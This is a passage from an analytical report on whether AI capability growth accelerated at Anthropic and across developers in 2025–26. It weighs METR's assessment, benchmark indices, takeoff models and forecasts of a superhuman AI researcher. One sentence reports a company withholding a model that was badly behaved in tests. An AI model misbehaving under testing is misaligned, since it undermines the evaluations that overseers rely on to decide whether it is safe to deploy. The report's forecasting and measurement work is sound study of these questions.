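The jump is 5.8 points in every row, and only the time it covers changes. Anthropic fitted its lines to the scores themselves, so its ratios differ somewhat from the formula's. If we replace Mythos Preview with Opus 4.7 and keep the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the formula gives a ratio of 1.4 instead of 3.6.

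Opus 4.7 didn't lower Anthropic's estimates, because it set no record and the calculation uses only record models. The frontier never falls, so a single high score keeps the growth rate up until the old trend reaches that score. At 13.6 points a year, the old trend would get there around September 2026. If the high score was a one-time jump, scores from later models would then follow a line parallel to the old trend and 5.8 points above it, whereas a lasting acceleration would take them further and further above that line.

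Opus 4.7 is also weak evidence that capability growth had not sped up. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. Because Opus 4.7 was the smaller model, its place on the old trend shows that smaller models kept their pace, but not whether larger ones had sped up. And if Mythos Preview was helping Anthropic's researchers, nine days was too little time for that help to affect the next release.

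### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the most thorough outside study of the question on November 5, 2026. From August 12 to October 29, its staff examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

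Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team wasn't unanimous, and METR said that a true speedup near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been surprising.

News reports and commentary gave different baselines for the comparison. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares the current pace with a year ago, and Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) compares it with the twelve months before October 2025. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both give a longer period that starts in March 2024. The baseline matters because the same recent growth looks like a larger acceleration when the earlier period was slower.

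The main public evidence is the AECI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The trend line rises by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

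The estimate is so sensitive because models increasingly score near the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks. As with the ECI, the choice of curve matters most for those scores, and the newest models have the most of them.

METR got a lower estimate of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, and their high earlier scores would then make the field's old pace look too fast.

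Based on the AECI scores that Kaplan published in December, OpenAI gained about 24 points a year between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. That is close to Anthropic's recent 29 points a year, although it comes from only two models and spans the arrival of reasoning models.

Readers can't check most of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where a redaction affected them. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It may be stronger evidence than the AECI trend, but METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

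### What unreleased models add

METR's data included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Companies release only some of the models they build, and they release those after a delay. Either the selection or the delay can hide a change in how fast capabilities are growing.

A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it doesn't change how fast the public frontier advances. If internal capability grows by 28 points a year and the company releases every model three months after finishing it, the public frontier also grows by 28 points a year, three months behind. But if the delay lengthens from one month to five over a year, outsiders see only eight months of progress in that year, and the public frontier rises by about 19 points.

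Public scores can also understate how quickly a company's best models are improving if it holds back the strongest one, because the scores then come from weaker models. A company may hold back a model because it is expensive to run, dangerous to release or badly behaved in tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump in capability at Mythos Preview and no change in the rate of improvement afterwards, but that the internal models' scores rule this out because they continue to climb away from the old trend. Adding the newest of these scores raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in the system card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models, to about 1.9.

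*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, shows that a mixture also fits, with AECI scores jumping once at Mythos Preview and then growing 1.63 times as fast as before. The figure is 1.69 if the faster growth starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model. The internal models are therefore good evidence against a jump alone, but they don't show that growth nearly doubled.

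They may also provide less independent evidence than the number of points on the chart suggests. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and their scores differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay thinks these are other versions of the same pretrained models. If so, an error in one version's score is likely to affect the other's too.

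The way models are dated may also exaggerate the speed-up. METR dated each unreleased model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. If the chart dates public models from their release, only the older points include a release delay. If growth were steady at 15 points a year and releases took two months, the newest internal model would appear 2.5 points too high, and growth over the final year would seem 1.17 times as fast as before. An error of that size could explain the whole increase from 1.7 to 1.9, but not most of the speed-up.

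### The estimates side by side

The table compares the main estimates for finished models, so it leaves out pretraining loss. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 come from a separate analysis, in which it found that growth in the time horizon also sped up that year, by 40%.

| Measure | Change dated to | Models covered | Later rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | April 2024 | Public, all developers | 1.9 |
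| Time horizon | October 2024 | Public, all developers | 1.4 |
| ECI, reasoning models only | No change from September 2024 to June 2026 | Public, all developers | about 1 |
| Time horizon, latest estimate against 2024–25 | 2026 | Public, all developers | about 1.1 |
| AECI, Anthropic's estimate | Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, up to Mythos Preview | 1.86 |
| AECI, Anthropic's estimate | Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, up to Mythos Preview | 4.28 |
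| AECI, METR's main estimate | October 2025 | Anthropic, including unreleased | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, METR's other assumptions | October 2025 | Anthropic, including unreleased | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, METR's wider comparison | October 2025 | All developers | 1.4 |
| AECI with a separate jump, dprkay | Mythos Preview, or ten weeks later | Anthropic, including unreleased | 1.63 or 1.69 |

The largest speed-ups since October 2025 all come from Anthropic's models. When every developer is included, the highest estimated speed-up is 1.4. Unreleased models can't be the main reason for the gap between Anthropic's estimates and those for all developers, because most of Anthropic's speed-up was visible before METR added the newest ones.

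A 1.4-fold speed-up would also have been hard to see on the public index by June 2026. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, so the faster rate would be about 20. The frontier gained 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The trend line would give a gain of 6.9 points over that period, and the faster rate would give 9.7. The actual gain is closer to the trend line, but the two predictions differ by less than the uncertainty in one recent score.

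Later scores fit the faster rate better. By November 22, the top ECI score had reached 173, about 4.6 points above the extended straight line. The rise since GPT-5.2 Pro is about 19 points a year, or 1.35 times the straight line's rate, which almost matches METR's figure for all developers. But this calculation depends on a single high endpoint, as Anthropic's April estimates did, and scores shift by about a point between index updates. In its December 5 research note, METR still found no bend in the ECI in 2026.

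### Could one larger model explain it?

Training an unusually large model can bring forward progress that would have come later. Todd considered this and chance the two most plausible explanations for Mythos Preview in spring 2026. If Anthropic increased its training compute more than usual for that model, it couldn't repeat the increase every few months, and capability growth would soon return to its old rate.

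Public ECI scores give some support to the idea that size mattered. Claude Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which is similar to Mythos Preview's 5.8 points above the old AECI line. On both indices, the new, more expensive class of model was about five points above the Opus class.

However, Bot Mutiny and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) both report that METR is confident faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. dprkay suggests that METR's conclusion may rule out only a faster doubling of compute. Mythos Preview could have been on the long-run compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it. In that case, the gap between the classes would reflect size, with no change in how fast Anthropic's compute was growing.

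A larger model therefore explains part of the April jump better than it explains the later gains. Anthropic's later models kept gaining relative to the old trend, and the Opus models also improved quickly. dprkay calculates that Anthropic's models, excluding the Mythos models, recently improved at a rate of 34.8 points a year, though some of that could be Opus catching up to Mythos if Anthropic trained newer Opus models on Mythos output.

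### Whose benchmarks are misleading?

Anthropic chooses the internal benchmarks in the AECI and can see them while it develops its models. A company that uses a test to make decisions will tend to build models that do well on it, even if it doesn't train them on the questions. If Anthropic used these benchmarks to make decisions more in 2026 than before, its AECI growth would overstate its general progress.

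An early comparison seemed to support this. Todd cites outside estimates that put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of the public ECI, although it was far ahead of the trend on the AECI. But a reader replied that those estimates were just Anthropic's AECI scores converted to the public scale. Because they didn't come from separate tests, they couldn't show whether Anthropic's own tests favoured its model.

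Fable 5's public score is a better check. In June 2026, it was about half a point above Epoch AI's straight-line trend, which was then at about 162. Anthropic's best public model was therefore on trend for the field, but well ahead of Anthropic's own earlier models. This is consistent with Anthropic having been behind and then catching up, so the AECI need not be badly inflated to explain it.

Tuning could also hide an acceleration. If other developers prepare their models for well-known public tests, their past scores are too high, and a real speed-up looks smaller when METR includes those scores. dprkay adds that researchers write new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, and developers train their models in response to new benchmarks. Either practice might make a combined index rise in a straighter line than true capability does.

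No published test distinguishes between these possibilities. One useful check would be to score old and new Claude models on tasks that no developer has seen and compare the growth rate with the AECI's. Kinniment and colleagues added new and longer tasks in November 2026, but they warn in the title of their update that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### One acceleration that arrived twice

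According to the best sceptical explanation, Anthropic sped up, but nothing new happened to AI progress. After METR's assessment appeared, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI. OpenAI's reasoning models overtook the others and dominated the frontier for a while, so the field's trend became OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not accelerate in the same way until late 2025, when their growth also roughly doubled.

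On this view, each company sped up once, when its large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning began to produce results, and the frontier's pace did not double twice. In an example with invented numbers, Company X speeds up from 7 points a year to 14 in 2024 and takes the lead. Company Y stays at 8 until late 2025, then speeds up to 16 and eventually overtakes X. Y's growth has doubled, but the frontier's growth rises only from 14 to 16 when Y takes over.

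This explains why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers are included, and why Epoch AI could fit a straight line to the public reasoning models. It also fits OpenAI's AECI scores, which grew almost as fast in 2024 and early 2025 as Anthropic's did later. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's late-2025 bend is visible on the ordinary ECI, without unreleased models.

But the timing doesn't fit this theory neatly. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in February 2025, and Kaplan attributes its gain over earlier versions to large-scale reinforcement learning. If that method was already working, it's unclear why Anthropic's faster growth began about eight months later. Perhaps the company needed more compute or better training tasks before the method had its full effect. METR's redacted evidence might settle this, but outsiders can't use it.

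### Could AI assistance have doubled the pace?

METR thinks AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. METR's 80% share gives about the same result, because 80% of a 90% increase is a 72% increase.

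Anthropic's statements suggest the same. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI had significantly increased research speed but had not doubled it. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. He also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed its early warning threshold.

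Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculates what a doubling would require. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply the whole increase, so they must arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of the amount of work. Combining the two steps gives:

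speed-up in capability growth = *s* + (1 − *s*) × √*L*

Here *s* is the share of earlier growth that came from training compute, and *L* is how many times faster AI makes researchers across all their work. By Cotra's figures, *s* is between a third and a half. The table uses 0.4.

| Speed-up of researchers' work (*L*) | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up in capability growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview | 1.2 times |
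| 4 times | Anthropic employees' average for Mythos Preview | 1.6 times |
| 7 times | What a doubling requires | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | Anthropic employees' average, October 2026 | 2.5 times |

Cotra raises the requirement to about 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. That is close to the 12 times Anthropic's employees reported.

Such self-reports may not be reliable. The employees answered informal polls by clicking emoji in Slack, and METR treats the October result as very loose evidence. Todd notes that in an earlier METR study, software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even the fourfold figure was very unlikely. It would mean that AI helped as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including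 time spent thinking and in meetings.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that if the extra code is as good as the earlier code, coding agents alone must make researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. Under the formula above, doubling researchers' output makes capability growth only 1.25 times as fast.

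Interviews at Anthropic suggest how AI could have a larger effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more. Yet an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and more experiments don't guarantee more useful results. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and a third favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it didn't involve AI.

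METR's estimate is large enough to warrant some caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues put the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November 2026 below 4%. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland and colleagues responded by changing their forecasts sharply. It is also reasonable to suspect that the estimate is somewhat too high, because the AECI evidence is consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

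Future models should help show whether Anthropic's growth sped up because of AI assistance or a late gain in reinforcement learning. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic's growth should speed up further as its models improve, and so should OpenAI's, since its researchers also rely heavily on AI. If Anthropic only repeated OpenAI's earlier acceleration, its AECI scores should keep rising steadily by about 29 points a year or less.

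## What does each measure imply about takeoff speed?

If capability keeps growing at Anthropic's recent pace, AI will go from roughly human level to far beyond it faster than if it grows at the public index's 14 points a year. How much faster depends largely on feedback, the extent to which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. The two takeoff models described below calculate this effect from effective compute, time horizons and estimates of how much AI helps researchers, and neither uses the number of releases.

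### Speed and continuity

A fast takeoff lasts months or perhaps a year or two, and a slow one lasts several years or longer, though forecasters use different cutoffs. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would mean much faster growth than today's, since an economy growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double.

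Continuity describes whether capability rises in small steps or jumps. Suppose human level and "far beyond it" are 60 points apart on some index. If AI gains 60 points a year in weekly steps of just over one point, takeoff is continuous but lasts only a year. If it gains 10 points a year and makes a single jump of 20, takeoff is discontinuous but lasts four years.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it delivers at once:

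size of jump in years = points above the old trend ÷ points per year on the old trend

A model that scores 5 points above a trend of 14 points a year is about four months ahead of it. The same 5 points would be ten months of progress on Epoch AI's slower trend of 6 points a year, but two months at Anthropic's recent rate of 29. A jump of a given size therefore represents less time when earlier growth was faster.

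Four months is tiny by historical standards. AI Impacts found that the first nuclear weapons increased explosive energy per unit of weight by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A model would have to beat the trend of 14 points a year by 140 points to jump ten years ahead, which is almost six times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The absence of such jumps is evidence of continuity, but it doesn't show that takeoff will be slow.

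### Davidson's compute-centred model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which treats progress as growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). Davidson first uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that can do everything people can. He then divides AI research, on both software and chips, into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to automate all of them than to automate 20% of them.

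If growth were steady, that gap would determine how long takeoff lasts:

years of takeoff = factors of ten in the gap ÷ factors of ten gained per year

Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold, or four factors of ten. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. Doubling the growth rate means gaining two factors of ten a year, a hundredfold increase, and takeoff then lasts two years. (Growing twentyfold a year would only shorten it to about three.)

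Growth speeds up in the model because AI takes over more of the research as it improves. The amount of research done depends on the share of tasks AI can do and on the computing power available to run it and to conduct experiments. More research raises algorithmic efficiency, which raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the tasks. In the example above, if the growth rate doubled once half the gap was closed, takeoff would last three years instead of four.

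Diminishing returns work against this feedback. Under the model's assumptions, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. Progress speeds up only if AI adds research effort faster than discoveries become harder to make.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Because compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, newer data moved the forecast about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

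### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI progresses from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its newer model, from December 2025, replaces the comparison with the brain by extrapolating measured performance. It has three stages:

1. AI improves until it is an "automated coder", which can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff.
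2. AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the company's best researcher. The group calls this a "superhuman AI researcher", because it makes all the human ones unnecessary.
3. AI continues the research without people until it reaches superintelligence, which the model defines as being twice as far above the best humans as they are above a typical professional.

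For the first stage, the group extrapolated METR's time horizon to a guessed threshold and adjusted for expected changes in compute, staff and help from AI. In the later stages, the outcome depends on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes more or less time than the one before. If *b* is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one and the first doubling takes *T* months, then:

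time for *n* doublings = T × (1 − bⁿ) ÷ (1 − b)

The table shows how long five doublings would take if the first took six months.

| Ratio (*b*) | Where it comes from | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fastest feedback the model allows | 12 months |
| 0.7 | The group's earlier *AI 2027* model | 17 months |
| 1.0 | Every doubling takes equally long | 30 months |
| 1.2 | Median in the December 2025 model | 45 months |

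These ratios isolate the effect of better research taste. In the median case, that alone would not make progress accelerate, because each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. Growing compute and better coding also speed up progress in the full model, so its takeoff is faster than the table suggests.

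When Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used his own settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder in under a year and a 43% chance that it would in under three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

An August 2026 revision to the AI Futures Project's forecast made the predicted takeoff slower. The project had previously assumed that better algorithms improve AI immediately, but it now simulates the training run a company needs before it can benefit from them. The forecast therefore depends a little on how often a company trains new models, but not on how often it releases them, because its researchers can use unreleased models.

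### Where each measure enters

The models need a measure of what AI can do, but they use only some of the measures in this report.

| Measure | Role in the two models | What its recent trend implies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of releases or records | None | Nothing about takeoff speed |
| ECI | Stands in for effective compute in the newer model | Steady growth, unless the high score of November 2026 begins a faster trend |
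| Arena rating | None | Its slowdown in 2026 would not delay a forecast |
| Time horizon | Helps set when AI can replace coders | Faster doubling brings that date forward by years |
| Remote Labor Index | None | Rapid progress towards automating remote work, a later milestone |
| Effective compute | Main quantity in both | Shorter takeoff if it grows faster |
| Pretraining loss | None directly | OpenAI's recent fall suggests faster growth in effective compute, by an unknown amount |

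The August version assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. It starts from a score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year. A milestone 30 points above that score would arrive in two years at that rate, or in one year if growth doubled.

But the group infers the ECI required for the automated-coder milestone from how quickly another measure, such as the time horizon, is rising. If ECI growth doubled while horizons kept doubling every four months, each ECI point would represent a smaller gain in coding ability in the model, and the milestone would move to a higher score, so the predicted date would hardly change. Faster ECI growth matters for this first stage only if the measures closer to real coding also start rising faster.

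Time horizons have a much larger effect. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required of an automated coder, at 80% success, from three years to one. These and other changes moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The shorter doubling time matters more than the lower threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, and reaching one working year, or about 2,000 hours, takes 10.7 doublings. That is 59 months at the old doubling time and 43 months if the horizon doubles every four months, a difference of 16 months. Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate.

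### If ability grows in a straight line

Exponential growth in time horizons may reflect linear growth in ability, with each extra unit of difficulty doubling the time a person needs. This interpretation alone doesn't change any forecast date. If an automated coder needs a horizon 10.7 doublings longer than today's, it also needs 10.7 more units of ability, and models would reach both on the same day.

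The date depends on whether horizons keep doubling at a constant pace. The AI Futures Project expects the doublings to speed up even without help from AI. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point the horizon will be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant pace never becomes infinite, so on this argument the doublings must eventually speed up.

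In December 2025, Kokotajlo calculated that replacing the accelerating curve with a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the recent four-month doubling time with the plain exponential moved the date up to 2030.

One reason to expect acceleration is that planning and correcting mistakes are general skills, so an AI that can finish tasks lasting several weeks should also manage tasks lasting several months. A reader of Todd's article on the early-2026 speed-up objected that this isn't true of people, since a junior programmer who can finish a large feature alone can't necessarily plan and lead a project lasting years. If the same is true of AI, its ability could keep growing steadily without a sharp rise in the length of tasks it can finish.

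In August 2026, the group added two other ways of setting the milestone because of this dispute. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group assumes uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

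Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from 2 to 20 would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028. If present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it would take 8.9 doublings, until about spring 2030.

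The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But it acknowledged that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed their existing views.

### How much research can AI do already?

These forecasts depend on how much AI speeds up research now, and companies have begun to publish figures on this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working without human help, succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October.

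The odds that OpenAI's agents succeeded rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, a factor of 2.8. On METR's tests, the gap between Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% time horizons implies that making a task twice as long divides the model's odds of success by about 1.7. If OpenAI's tasks behave similarly, its agents' time horizon doubled nearly twice in those seven months, or about once every 3.6 months, which is roughly the pace that METR measured. The comparison is rough, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents and may choose differently as the agents improve.

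Agents' success also varies greatly by type of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The heaviest users among the researchers spent as much as $23,000 a day on agents. That spending is evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't measure how much faster their research goes.

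If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people still did the rest, researchers would finish in 54% of the time, or work 1.85 times as fast. Capability would then grow only about 1.2 times as fast under the formula from Cotra's calculation in the previous part, because research also needs compute and some growth comes from larger training runs. The true effect could be smaller, since people have to check the agents' work, or larger, since agents can do shorter tasks more reliably and run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for.

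### From eight times the code to 1.5 times the growth

Kwa's calculation, mentioned in the previous part, starts from a different kind of evidence, the eightfold rise in code per contributor at Anthropic. Code is only part of research, so Kwa used a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs:

researcher's output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa puts at about half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises to about 2.8 times its earlier level, the square root of eight.

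The formula assumes that code can partly replace other work, such as thinking and planning. Kwa found that output rises nearly threefold whether code is a poor substitute for that work or a good one. If it is a poor substitute, AI must have made coding enormously faster to produce eight times as much code, and researchers can spend the time they save on other work. If it is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and those extra hours account for part of the eightfold increase.

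A weaker assumption is that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line written by a person. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for each finished task (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. Nate Rush, who disagreed with the size of Kwa's conclusion, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value.

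The speed of research depends on compute as well as researchers' output. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that, if compute stays the same, research speed grows roughly as researchers' output to the power of 0.55. The last column below assumes, as before, that 40% of past capability growth came from training compute and the rest from research.

| Assumption about the extra code | Equivalent code | Researcher output | Research speed | Capability growth |
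|---|---|---|---|---|
| As useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.8 times as long | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.5 times as long, and half of it nearly worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |

An eightfold increase in code therefore supports only a 1.2 to 1.5 times increase in capability growth, probably. These figures leave out AI's help with work other than coding. They are also from the second quarter of 2026, and code per contributor was rising fast, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of that rise, because AI was already writing most of the code when the rise began.

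### Self-sustaining research in 2027?

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, led several forecasters to predict that takeoff would start within about a year. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

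Lifland and colleagues compared several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the current speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help to research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
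| Exponential growth in employees' self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

Mowshowitz treats this agreement as a sign that time is running out, and quotes a similar extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. But the methods mostly rely on the same two sources, METR's estimate and Anthropic's data about its own staff, so an error in either would affect several rows.

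The earliest date also comes from an unusual set of simulations. In the group's model, a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was very unlikely, even with the most aggressive settings. Keeping only the simulations that match that figure leaves mostly those with the strongest feedback. This is reasonable if 1.7 is correct, but it selects the wrong simulations if 1.7 is too high. Also requiring a match with the group's estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moves the forecast later, because it excludes simulations in which progress was expected to accelerate even faster.

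Projections of the speed-up depend heavily on the November 2026 figure. Suppose the part of the speed-up above 1 grows by the same factor every six months. A rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November means that this part grew 3.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.7. If that growth continued, the speed-up would reach 3.5 by May 2027 and 9.6 by November 2027. If the true figure for November 2026 is 1.3, the part above 1 grew only 1.5-fold, and the speed-up would be 1.7 in November 2027.

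### Bottlenecks and doubts about the scales

Those who expect a slower takeoff usually point to inputs that AI can't easily multiply, such as the chips needed for experiments. A project with far more coding labour than computing power gains little from more labour. In December 2025, Kokotajlo also thought that the faster benchmark growth since 2024 might be temporary, because companies had scaled up reinforcement learning from a low level and couldn't continue at that pace once it took up most of their training compute. But in April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that newer models' time horizons were still following the faster trend, and they moved their forecasts earlier.

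In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project suggested that AI's judgement and alignment may improve more slowly than its technical skill. This is another possible bottleneck, because researchers would then have to keep checking its work. To allow for steps that can't be sped up, he gave a 25% chance that going from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take at least six months, whatever the model predicted.

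Takeoff would also take longer if progress were slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, before any adjustment for slower growth in compute and staff. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

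Naam rejects the scale that many of these forecasts are based on. Extrapolating from METR's data and the ECI, Naam calculates that the best models in September 2026 should have completed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies 80% horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Some of this gap may come from requiring 80% success on real work. If a tenth of the tasks researchers assign are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Anthropic's models may also be ahead of those in Naam's comparison, though Anthropic has not published equivalent data.

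Even if the gap is real, its effect on takeoff depends on how fast the horizon on real work is growing. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings. If the horizon on real work doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's trend, it is about two years behind. If it doubles only once a year, it will take about seven years to reach the level that Naam's extrapolation gives for September 2026.

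## Do more frequent releases give more warning or less?

More frequent releases let outsiders see a dangerous capability coming slightly sooner, but doubling the growth rate removes far more warning than frequent releases add. Frequent releases can also reduce warning if testers have too little time with each model, or if the testing rules don't cover small gains.

### A capability ten points away

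Suppose a dangerous capability lies 10 index points above today's best public model. The time until models reach it is that distance divided by the rate of capability growth. They would take 8.6 months at 14 points a year, the ECI's trend for reasoning models, and 4.3 months at 28 points a year, which is close to Anthropic's recent pace on its own index.

The number of releases doesn't affect either figure, but it does affect how far a new model can overshoot the danger level, because the frontier keeps rising between releases. The largest possible overshoot is the growth rate multiplied by the time between releases. The table assumes that a company released its best model today and continues on a regular schedule.

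| Time between releases | Largest overshoot at 14 points a year | Safer models released first | Largest overshoot at 28 points a year | Safer models released first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 points | 0 | 28 points | 0 |
| 6 months | 7 points | 1 | 14 points | 0 |
| 2 months | 2.3 points | 4 | 4.7 points | 2 |
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 8 | 2.3 points | 4 |

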